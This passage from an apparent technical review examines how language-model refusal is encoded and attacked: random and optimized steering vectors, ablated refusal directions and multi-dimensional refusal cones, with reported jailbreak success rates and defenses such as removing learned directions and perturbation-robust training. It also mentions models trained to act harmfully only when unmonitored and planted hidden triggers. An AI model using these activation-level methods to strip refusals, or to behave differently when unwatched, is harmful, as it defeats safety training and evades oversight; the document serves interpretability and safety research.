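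Averaging has this effect if every successful vector has a small component along one shared direction. The unrelated parts of the vectors mostly cancel, while the shared component stays. If each of n vectors has a small cosine c with the shared direction and is otherwise independent of the rest, the cosine of their average with that direction is about

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{n}\,c.$$

If a tenth of random vectors succeed, and they are the tenth that point furthest along the shared direction, their average cosine with it would be only about 0.027 at a width of 4,096, which is too small to notice in any one vector. The average of 20 such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.12. The experiment's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every random vector breaks refusal in its own way, but it doesn't identify the shared direction, which could be the refusal direction, the readout or something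 else that makes models more compliant.

These results set a baseline of about 4% to 5% for optimized perturbations of moderate length on models of this size. A 5% success rate is therefore no evidence that an optimized vector's direction works better than a random one. The baseline rises with vector length. In the same averaging experiment, where the researchers chose the strength to maximize compliance, single random vectors made the 70-billion-parameter Llama comply about a quarter of the time.

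### Vectors built for other traits

Contrastive steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so they are not random, but most have nothing to do with refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, self-awareness and openness. They used the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often each steered model answered the JailbreakBench requests, as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

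On the plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with a template, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. The meaning of the trait poorly predicted the effect. Steering toward sycophancy made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them harder.

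A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety much better. Vectors that made models less safe, such as those for sycophancy and self-awareness, had negative cosines with the refusal direction, and vectors that made models safer had positive ones. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the success rate changed with steering strength and compared this slope with the vector's cosine. With one of the two templates, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, a cosine of −0.1 corresponded to a rise in the success rate of about 19 points per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, showed no such relationship with that template, though it did with the other one and on plain requests. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors and doesn't adjust for differences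 in their length.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it. Unlike directional ablation, this leaves the model's own refusal signal in place. The average change in success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have fallen to zero if the overlap were the whole cause. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen with one template, for example, the change went from 20.6 points to 17.4.

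The cosine with the refusal direction predicts most of the differences in effect between vectors, yet removing the component along that direction leaves most of their effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one dimension and the remaining vector still overlaps with other parts of it, or that later layers turn the remaining vector back into something that affects refusal.

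A single readout that differs from the refusal direction would also produce this pattern. Suppose the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the readout, and a steering vector of length 1 has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction and −0.25 with the readout. Removing the vector's refusal component changes its effect on the readout from −0.25 to −0.20, a reduction of one fifth. If the vectors for different traits weaken refusal in similar ways, their overlaps with the refusal direction and with the readout will rise and fall together. Their cosine with the refusal direction will then predict their effects well, even though the refusal component accounts for only a small part of those effects.

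In a later experiment, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used gradient descent to find a better component to remove from each steering vector. They trained a direction so that, with it removed, the vector would no longer reduce refusals but would keep its intended effect on the trait and not make the model refuse harmless requests. They tested three traits on three models, with plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had left out of training. The table gives the average attack success rates.

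| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction undid nearly all the damage on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. The vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect on average. Here optimization clearly found something that the difference in means missed.

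The optimizer may not have found a separate refusal mechanism. Removing a component can reverse a vector's effect on the readout, not just cancel it. In the example above, where the effect was −0.25, removing a direction halfway between the steering vector and the reverse of the readout would change it to +0.375, so the vector would promote refusal. Li and Kasneci observed something similar in a test on Llama, where false refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points when they dropped both constraints. An optimizer with access to the model's output can exploit this, whereas removing the refusal direction has a fixed effect. Such a reversal probably also explains why success rates on the Qwen models fell below the unsteered level.

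The learned directions are also evidence about how many dimensions are involved. Directions for different traits had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84 with each other, far above chance but well below 1. The average of the three directions partly worked on a vector for a fourth trait, sycophancy, cutting the rise in success rate from 10.6 points to 4.7. In a test on one Qwen model, removing two, four or eight directions instead of one brought little benefit. The success rate was 8.7, 6.8 and 6.0 points below the unsteered level, compared with 6.8 for a single direction. Removing two directions also eliminated more than half of the vector's intended effect. If these vectors weakened refusal through several independent mechanisms, one would expect removing more directions to help more.

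Steering for things other than personality traits can cause this kind of interference too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studies one vector meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests and another meant to make it format its replies as JSON, a standard data format. It warns that benign steering can increase the risk of jailbreaks.

### Vectors optimized on a single example

Mack and Turner's 2024 method, MELBO (short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), uses gradient descent without a target reply. It trains vectors of a fixed length to change the activations of later layers as much as possible, and the researcher then looks at what each vector does. Mack and Turner searched 32 vectors for ones that suppress refusal and found 2. One such vector, trained on a single prompt, suppressed refusal on many other prompts. The method also found vectors that made a model reason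 step by step, and it uncovered hidden triggers that researchers had planted in a model.

The rate for MELBO vectors, 2 out of 32 or 6%, measures something different from the similar rate for random vectors. A random vector that succeeds usually does so on a few requests, while the two MELBO vectors changed the model's behavior in general. The search had no information about refusal, so the fact that it found these vectors suggests that refusal is one of the behaviors to which later layers are most sensitive. The other 30 vectors did something else, which shows the limits of optimizing for change alone.

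Dunefsky and Cohan added a training target in *One-shot optimized steering vectors mediate safety-relevant behaviors in LLMs* (2025). They trained each vector on one prompt, either to make a chosen reply more probable or to make the model's usual refusal less probable. To check whether a vector had only memorized how to produce one reply to one prompt, they tested it on the requests in HarmBench.

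The researchers trained 24 vectors on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, each on a single prompt. The best had an attack success rate of 96.9%, so optimizing on one example can produce a vector that suppresses refusal on nearly all test requests. But only three of the 24 exceeded 70%, and the results varied widely with the training prompt. The 96.9% is also somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 24 results on the test set. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the researchers optimized a vector on one prompt and checked it on a handful of validation requests before running the full test, where it reached 93.1%.

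They also checked whether the Llama vector did more than make the model start its reply agreeably. When they wrote an agreeable opening into the reply and let the unmodified model continue, the success rate was 30.0%. The vector must therefore have changed more than the first few words. It also generalized to other requests, which is further evidence that it affected whether the model refused, since a vector that encoded only one reply would be of little use on a different request.

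Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity with each other, both for refusal and for the other behaviors they studied. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner had reported a similar result in 2024. Each example may have led the optimizer to its own way of disabling refusal, but low cosine similarity alone doesn't establish this.

Low cosines between optimized vectors are weak evidence that the vectors work through different mechanisms. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same readout and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, even though both work through that readout. The remaining parts could come from random starting values, or from features of the one training prompt that have nothing to do with refusal. Training on many prompts instead of one would average out most of the prompt-specific part.

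A second measurement fits the single-readout explanation better. For refusal, Dunefsky and Cohan moved in a straight line from one optimized vector to another and found that the loss didn't increase along the way. A shared readout component would explain this, because the halfway point keeps that component in full while the unrelated parts shrink. If each vector disabled a different mechanism, the halfway point would apply each vector at only half strength and could easily fail to disable either mechanism. The test is not conclusive, because half strength may be enough when the vectors are long. Low cosines among the vectors also don't determine how much each one overlaps with the refusal direction, which has to be measured separately.

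In another experiment, on a behavior other than refusal, optimization succeeded where a contrastive vector had failed. Clymer and colleagues (2024) had trained models to choose harmful actions in role-play scenarios only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring them. They computed a contrastive vector using only prompts on which such a model behaved well. Both adding and subtracting it made the model choose harmful actions, so it didn't represent the choice between harmful and benign actions. Dunefsky and Cohan optimized a vector on one of those prompts. Adding their best vector switched the choice from benign to harmful in 93.4% of cases, and subtracting it switched harmful choices to benign ones in 83.4%.

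The comparison favors optimization partly because a difference in means needs examples of both behaviors, and the researchers were allowed only one. With optimization, the target reply can supply the other behavior. Averaging is easier for refusal, because anyone can collect harmful and harmless prompts, and a chat model will refuse most of the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones.

### Perturbations computed for each prompt

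The last step is to compute a new perturbation for every prompt. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, did this mainly to measure how fragile safety training is. Their measure starts from the reply y that the unperturbed model gives to a prompt x, usually a refusal, and asks how improbable that reply is:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}).$$

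Here π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The researchers perturb the activations, recalculate the sum, and take the increase as a sign of fragility. If a modest perturbation makes the model's own refusal much less probable, the refusal was not very stable. The measure needs no target reply, so it works the same way on any prompt or model.

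This measure records how far a model moves from its original reply, but not what kind of reply replaces it. A refusal can become improbable because the model complies or because it produces gibberish. Gu and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge whether the perturbed replies were harmful.

Gu and colleagues compared random and optimized perturbations on 100 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. They made each optimized perturbation with a single gradient step per prompt, which is far less optimization than in the attacks of Schwinn and colleagues. They rescaled both kinds so that each perturbation had the same mean and standard deviation across its coordinates as the activation it was added to. A vector's squared length depends only on those two numbers and the width of the model, so each perturbation is exactly as long as the activation. The perturbations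 are longer than the random vectors in the main test of Korznikov and colleagues, although Gu and colleagues call them small.

The researchers perturbed one layer at a time and reported two success rates. The first is the rate at the single most vulnerable layer. The second is the share of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer.

| Model | Random, best layer | Gradient, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
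|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |

At the best single layer, one gradient step raised the success rate by 29 points on the Qwen chat model and 41 points on the Llama one. Length and number of attempts are equal there, so most of that gain should come from direction. Optimization appears to add almost nothing in the any-layer figures, because random perturbations already succeed on nearly every request when each request gets one attempt per layer. With 28 layers, a success rate of only 8% per layer would produce at least one success on about 90% of requests if the attempts were independent.

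Optimization helped the base models less, with a gain of 18 points on Qwen and a loss of 5 on Llama. Base models have no refusal training and answer some harmful requests without any intervention. The larger gains on the chat models are a hint that the gradient acts on something safety training added, though two pairs of models are too few to be sure. On the two chat models, the best-layer rates were only 28% and 49% when Gu and colleagues calculated the gradient from a refusal instead of a harmful reply.

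Random perturbations did about ten times better in Gu and colleagues' experiments than in those of Korznikov and colleagues, on versions of the same two models. This could be because Gu and colleagues used longer perturbations, reported results for the most vulnerable layer, and used a different judge and different requests. A random baseline from one study therefore can't serve as the control for an optimized attack in another.

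Gu and colleagues then trained models to resist such perturbations. They collected 4,862 cases in which a perturbation had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, recorded the layer where each occurred, and set aside 40% for testing. During fine-tuning, they added random perturbations at the vulnerable layers and trained the model to give its original reply anyway. Afterwards, they averaged the new weights with the old ones in a proportion that limited the drop in accuracy on a commonsense test to 5 points.

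On the test cases, the success rate around the most vulnerable layer fell from 57% to 22% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model and from 29% to 9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama improved much less, from 35% to 28%. The three chat models' scores on grade-school math problems dropped by 1 to 4 points.

These tests use random perturbations, the same kind used to train the models, whereas latent adversarial training uses perturbations optimized against the model. A random perturbation has only a tiny component along any particular direction, so a model can learn to tolerate a lot of random perturbation and still be very sensitive along its readout, which an optimizer would target. Gu and colleagues found, on 20 samples from a small Llama base model, that the loss changed much more sharply along the gradient direction than along a random one.

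### Why success rates cannot settle the question

The success rates for per-prompt perturbations show that following a gradient works better than choosing a perturbation at random. They don't show whether the gradient leads to the refusal direction, because several different kinds of perturbation would produce the same rate. One might move the activation backward along the refusal direction. Another might follow a readout that only partly overlaps with that direction. A third might write the beginning of the target reply into the residual stream without changing the refusal decision.

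To tell these apart, a researcher can split each perturbation δ into the part along the refusal direction and the rest:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = (\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\mathsf{T}}\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_{\perp}.$$

The size of a perturbation's component along the refusal direction is not enough to determine whether the rest of the perturbation matters. Suppose a perturbation is as long as the activation and has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, in a model of width 4,096. The cosine's magnitude is about 13 times what is typical for a random perturbation, but 96% of the perturbation's squared length is orthogonal to the refusal direction. Even so, moving the activation against the refusal direction by a fifth of its length might be enough to stop the refusal, and the orthogonal component might have no effect.

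The researcher therefore has to run the model with each part separately. If only the part along the refusal direction works, optimization has found the known direction plus irrelevant components. If the rest works alone, the perturbation uses something that the difference in means leaves out. It could still act through the same readout, since many directions overlap with it, so this result would narrow down the possibilities but not prove that a second mechanism exists.

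Comparing a per-prompt perturbation with a universal vector of the same length shows how much the perturbation gains from being fitted to one prompt. The comparison should also include a random vector of that length, because random vectors of the same length as the activation already succeed fairly often.

Transfer between prompts can also help distinguish perturbations that suppress refusal from those that carry the wording of their target. A perturbation that suppresses refusal should make the model answer a new request, while one that carries its target's wording should be of little use or produce a reply to the wrong question. If single perturbations transfer poorly, averaging them over many prompts may still reveal a weak shared component, as it did for random vectors. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the perturbations were specific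 to their targets or that nonlinear layers made the most effective direction vary from prompt to prompt, even with only one refusal mechanism.

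## Directions trained by gradient descent

A direction trained on many prompts at once can encode little of the wording of any one reply, so if it works differently from the difference in means, the reason more likely concerns refusal itself. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained such directions for seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

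The researchers avoided most of the mismatches that can spoil such a comparison. The learned direction and the difference in means came from the same prompts and the same layer, and both vectors had the same length whenever they added or subtracted them. The same automatic judge scored the replies in both cases.

### Three training aims

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it toward three goals. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged, while adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

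Arditi and colleagues used much the same criteria to choose their refusal direction, but they considered only a list of candidates computed from average activations, whereas gradient descent can search all directions in activation space.

A direction trained for one of the first two aims may not achieve the other. On Llama 3, ablating a direction trained only to induce refusal when added had a success rate of just 20%, compared with over 80% for directions trained for both aims. The linear model predicts this, since overlap with the readout is enough for addition but not for ablation.

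Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate target replies for training. They ablated it to collect the model's answers to harmful requests and added it to collect refusals of harmless ones. They note that any effective attack could have supplied the targets. Using the difference in means gives the optimizer examples in the model's own style, but it also rewards a direction for reproducing its effects.

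### Success rates and side effects

The table gives success rates on the JailbreakBench requests. Without intervention, the models answered between 0.3% and 9.1% of them. The last row is a simple average of the seven models.

| Model | Ablation, difference in means | Ablation, learned direction | Subtraction, difference in means | Subtraction, learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6% | 79.9% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
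| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 76.8% | 68.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 74.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5% | 67.6% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2% | 75.7% | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| Average | 72.1% | 71.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% |

Under ablation, the two directions perform almost equally well. Under subtraction, the learned direction does better by four points on average, and the smallest and largest Qwen models account for most of the gain. This result shows that the learned direction generalizes to subtraction, which its training didn't include.

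The advantage is much smaller on the two other sets of harmful requests tested, averaging 1.2 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.2 points on StrongREJECT over the same seven models. On StrongREJECT, subtracting the learned direction worked 8 points worse than subtracting the difference in means on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 7 points worse on the larger Gemma.

If the readout were linear and the difference in means only roughly approximated it, a trained vector of the same length should have done far better under subtraction, but the margin was small. Either the difference in means was already fairly efficient, or both vectors were so long that efficiency hardly mattered. Repeating the comparison with shorter vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

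The learned direction has a clearer advantage in side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 61.1 without intervention. Ablating the difference in means lowered it to 52.8, while ablating the learned direction lowered it only to 56.7. The average loss over the seven models was 5.6 points with the difference in means and 3.1 with the learned direction. Both directions had much smaller effects on tests of general knowledge, science and grade-school math, and the learned direction's effect was usually the smaller of the two.

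This advantage arises partly because gradient descent explicitly penalizes changes to harmless replies, whereas the usual difference-in-means procedure can only reject candidate directions that change them too much. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, only one candidate passed this filter. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, putting more weight on harmless replies during training at first reduced the side effects with little loss in success rate, but past a certain point the success rate dropped sharply.

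The result also fits the distinction between a pattern and a filter. An optimizer can leave out components of the difference in means that matter for other tasks, so the direction it finds may be more precise without making the model comply more often.

A more precise direction also helps with defense. When Wollschläger and colleagues added each direction to Gemma 2 2B at various strengths, the learned direction gave an equal or better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

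In *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026) found that across 15 models at default settings, the learned direction was on average less effective than the difference in means. They also found that effectiveness depended on how far the activations moved as well as on the direction.

### Refusal cones

Two directions that both control refusal might be isolated cases or members of a larger family. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions in which every direction works. They trained n vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to bₙ, and defined the refusal cone as the set of all their positive combinations:

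$$\mathcal{R}_n = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

In two dimensions the cone is a right-angled wedge, and in three dimensions it resembles the inside corner of a room. The multipliers can't be negative because reversing a vector that promotes refusal would make it weaken refusal. Training applies the same three aims to the edges of the cone and to random directions inside it.

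The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They measured how well a cone worked by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. The weakest of the sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions rose. When no set of edge vectors met the criteria, the researchers kept the set whose sampled directions worked best overall. A five-dimensional cone in these results is therefore a region where many directions suppress refusal, but some do so poorly.

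In larger Qwen models, the cones could have more dimensions before the success rates fell. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream leaves room for more distinct directions. The stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, and nearly all directions in the Qwen models could induce it, even in the larger cones.

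A single linear readout can also produce a cone, since the directions that work under subtraction at a large enough dose fill half of the activation space. The edge vectors are at right angles to each other, so their overlaps with the readout w have to share a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos^2(\mathbf{b}_i,\mathbf{w}) \le 1.$$

The weakest edge can therefore have a cosine with the readout of at most 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two dimensions, 0.5 for four and 0.45 for five. Directions near the middle of the cone can still align closely with the readout. So a model with only one refusal mechanism would show the pattern the researchers observed, in which the worst directions get worse as dimensions are added.

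Ablation is harder to explain this way because its effect on the refusal score depends on the ablated direction's overlap with the readout multiplied by its overlap with the activation. If the activation points along the readout and five edges share the overlap equally, ablating one edge removes only a fifth of the refusal score, which would often be too little to prevent refusal. An optimizer can remove more by using parts of the activation unrelated to refusal, and ablating at every layer may compound the effect. The high-dimensional cones are therefore some evidence against the simplest single-readout model, but they don't rule it out.

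The researchers also tested whether different directions in the cone work on different requests. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and, for each request, kept the one that worked best. For comparison, they ablated a single learned direction, generated the same number of replies with some randomness, and kept the best reply. Choosing among directions gave a higher success rate with few attempts, but the advantage faded as attempts increased.

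Wollschläger and colleagues take the early advantage as a sign that the directions capture complementary aspects of refusal. It could also arise because switching directions changes a reply more than resampling does, so a few attempts cover more possibilities. Nonlinear layers could also explain it, since they can make the most effective direction vary from prompt to prompt within a single mechanism. If some requests had depended on a direction that the single vector couldn't affect, part of the advantage would probably have remained however many replies the researchers sampled.

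Success in this test rose with the cone's dimension and leveled off at four. The researchers suggest that Gemma 2 2B does not support a larger cone, but their search may have missed a fifth direction.

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) reran the cone procedure on four Qwen models with different requests and judges. This experiment ablated several cone directions together, unlike the sampling test.

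| Model | Difference in means | One cone direction | Three cone directions | Five cone directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 52% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 23% | 28% | 34% |

On the first three models, one cone direction did about as well as the difference in means, and four more added only 3 to 5 points. If refusal depended on five mechanisms of similar importance, removing all five should have made a larger difference. On Qwen3 8B, the learned directions did clearly better than the difference in means, but five of them still left most refusals in place.

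In a control experiment, ablating random directions did not reduce refusal, except on the smallest model, where jailbreak success rose from 22% to 45%. Part of the result for that model may therefore come from damage unrelated to refusal. Winninger considers measurement the main weakness of the study, because a language-model judge's scores can change with its instructions.

A single direction also does little on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that, like Qwen3 8B, is newer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removed the model's refusal across varied requests. One direction reversed 4% of the refusals while keeping the replies coherent. Another removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the model write incoherent text.

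The paper concludes that refusal in this model is distributed over many components. Alternatively, the model may revise its decision while it reasons in text before answering, so a direction taken from one point would miss later decisions. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3 8B, though, because a single direction works on the smaller Qwen3 models, which also reason. The failure of the directions tried so far doesn't determine how many would be enough.

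### Representational independence

The edges of a refusal cone are constructed to be at right angles to each other, but ablating one can still weaken another in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered activation.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by training a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. They ran the model on harmful prompts and measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at each layer. Ablating the difference in means weakened the learned direction in later layers, and ablating the learned direction also weakened the difference in means.

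To find directions without this connection, they defined representational independence. Let h⁽ˡ⁾ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let h⁽ˡ⁾ with the subscript −b be the activation in a run where direction b has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer in question,

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)},\mathbf{a}\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{b}},\mathbf{a}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)},\mathbf{b}\big)=\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{-\mathbf{a}},\mathbf{b}\big).$$

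The researchers added a penalty to the loss for any change in these cosines. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and the difference in means barely affected each other's expression, and ablating the new direction still suppressed refusal. The researchers then trained further directions, each independent of the difference in means and all earlier directions. These suppressed refusal far more often than random vectors did, but success fell with each new direction.

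The independent directions became weaker individually, but removing them together was effective. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction the researchers removed. It passed the rate for the difference in means once they removed four or more, but rose little after that. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that multiple distinct mechanisms drive it.

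Gradient descent could find a direction inside a model that no prompt affects. To check, the researchers used GCG to search for appended text that would elicit an agreeable reply and suppress the first independent direction. The resulting strings greatly reduced the direction's expression and made the model answer 36% of the requests, about the same rate as ablating the direction.

This shows that text can change activations along the direction. But the search was designed to find such text, so the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work this way. The strings may also have suppressed the difference-in-means direction, as Arditi and colleagues' optimized string did. The similar success rates are therefore weak evidence that the independent direction was responsible for the jailbreaks.

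### Independent directions and separate mechanisms

Representational independence rules out one simple explanation for several refusal directions, that the model uses one of them to produce another, but the directions could still feed into a shared decision in a later layer. Suppose a model has one detector for dangerous topics and another for malicious intent, and each detector, when active, writes one unit along its own direction. A later layer adds the two values, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 1.5.

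A typical harmful prompt has a score of 2, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction lowers the score to 1 without changing the expression of the other direction, so the model complies. Adding two units of either direction to a harmless prompt that scores 0 makes the model refuse. Both directions would pass all the tests, although the model makes only one decision. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether "mechanism" means the detectors or the decision.

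*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) considers whether two refusal components in Gemma 2 9B are separate circuits or two classifiers that feed the same refusal step. The paper favors separate circuits because one component starts to affect refusal at a much earlier layer than the other. But two classifiers that feed a shared step could also finish at different layers, so the difference doesn't rule out that explanation.

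The gain from removing several directions together has a similar ambiguity. If k orthogonal directions have cosines c₁ to cₖ with a single readout, the best direction that anyone can build from them has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2+\dots+c_k^2}.$$

Four directions that each have a cosine of 0.4 with the readout would together cover as much of it as one direction with a cosine of 0.8. Removing more of them would then make the model comply more often, even though they all act through one decision. Removing differences in means from several layers would help little more than removing one if they point in similar directions, because they would cover mostly the same part of the readout.

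The Gemma 2 2B result is good evidence that the difference in means misses much of what an optimizer can use to suppress refusal in this model. It is weaker evidence that the rest belongs to a separate mechanism. Suppose that the independent directions are roughly orthogonal to the difference in means and to each other, and that the share of the readout covered by the ablated directions determines how well ablation works. Four independent directions could then outperform the difference in means only if its cosine with the readout were below about 0.71. This number is only illustrative, because real ablation also depends on the activations.

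Another reason for caution is that Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction, including the independent ones, on the same target replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Those replies came from intervening on the difference in means, so each new direction was trained to reproduce the effect of that intervention. Because nonlinear layers can turn different changes at one layer into nearly the same activation later, directions that look independent in the cosine measurements could still lead to the same later computation. The targets may also have kept the optimizer from finding ways to suppress refusal that lead to a different kind of reply.

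The measurement of independence is also limited because it compares cosines only at the last token of the prompt. According to the study's main text, the training penalty applies at that token too, but the appendix describes an average over the instruction's tokens that leaves out the final layers. Neither version covers the tokens of the reply, where ablation also takes place. A cosine also measures only how strongly one direction is present, so two interventions could leave each other's cosines unchanged and still interact through other parts of the activation.

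The falling success rates have several possible explanations. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that each additional constraint makes the optimization harder, or that the model has a limited number of independent directions. A single readout would also produce a decline, because each direction uses up part of the remaining overlap. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. The number of directions they found therefore depends partly on how many candidates they trained.

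Testing whether directions differ in their effects is not enough either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* compared two ways of computing vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment. The cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The paper counts such vectors as equivalent, but their similar scores may mean that neither vector had much effect. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point partly in opposite directions, so if both had strong effects, those effects would probably differ.

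*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares directions for different kinds of request. It uses steering and ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but not to establish causal mediation. A test for separate mechanisms would have to trace each intervention's effects through the later layers and check whether they converge before the model starts its reply.

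### Refusal wording and the number of dimensions

The number of directions may also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints from several stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and ablating a difference in means had almost no effect. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and the same method found a direction whose removal reduced refusal.

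To measure how many dimensions the change occupied, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation on each harmful prompt and arranged the results as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank of this matrix is

$$\mathrm{sr}(\mathbf{M}) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the singular values σᵢ measure how much the rows extend along each of a set of orthogonal directions, and σ₁ is the largest. The stable rank is 1 if all rows lie along the same line and grows as they spread more evenly over several directions. For sets of 60 harmful prompts it was only about 1 to 3.

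This is compatible with cones of four or five dimensions, because stable rank describes where the activations on harmful prompts lie, while a cone describes which interventions change the model's behavior. Even if all harmful prompts differed from harmless ones along a single line, many intervention directions could still overlap with the readout.

Labunets attributes the low stable rank partly to how repetitively training refusals begin. If every refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the final activations on all harmful prompts toward the vector for that word. Different opening words push them in different directions. For the matrix of target words, the stable rank is exactly one divided by the share of the most common opening, so a single opening gives 1 and four equally common ones give 4. Later calculations change this value, but more varied openings should still spread the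 activations out more.

To test this, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every copy was trained on the same questions, but the number of different words that began the refusals varied from 1 to 16 between copies. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. In copies trained on more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference in means reduced refusal less.

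A larger number of refusal directions may therefore reflect more varied wording in the training data rather than additional ways of recognizing harm. The experiment covers one small model and a few dozen prompts, so it can't explain the differences between the larger Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It also removed only one vector at a time. Varied openings made that vector less effective, but removing several directions together might still have worked.

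## What different vectors do inside the model

To learn whether two different vectors suppress refusal through the same later computation, researchers trace what each vector does in the layers between the intervention and the reply. They cannot determine this from cosine similarities or success rates.

### Activation patching and circuits

The standard tool for this is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only handles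 the sentence's language has no effect, because both prompts are in English. Ablating a component, by contrast, disturbs all the information it carries.

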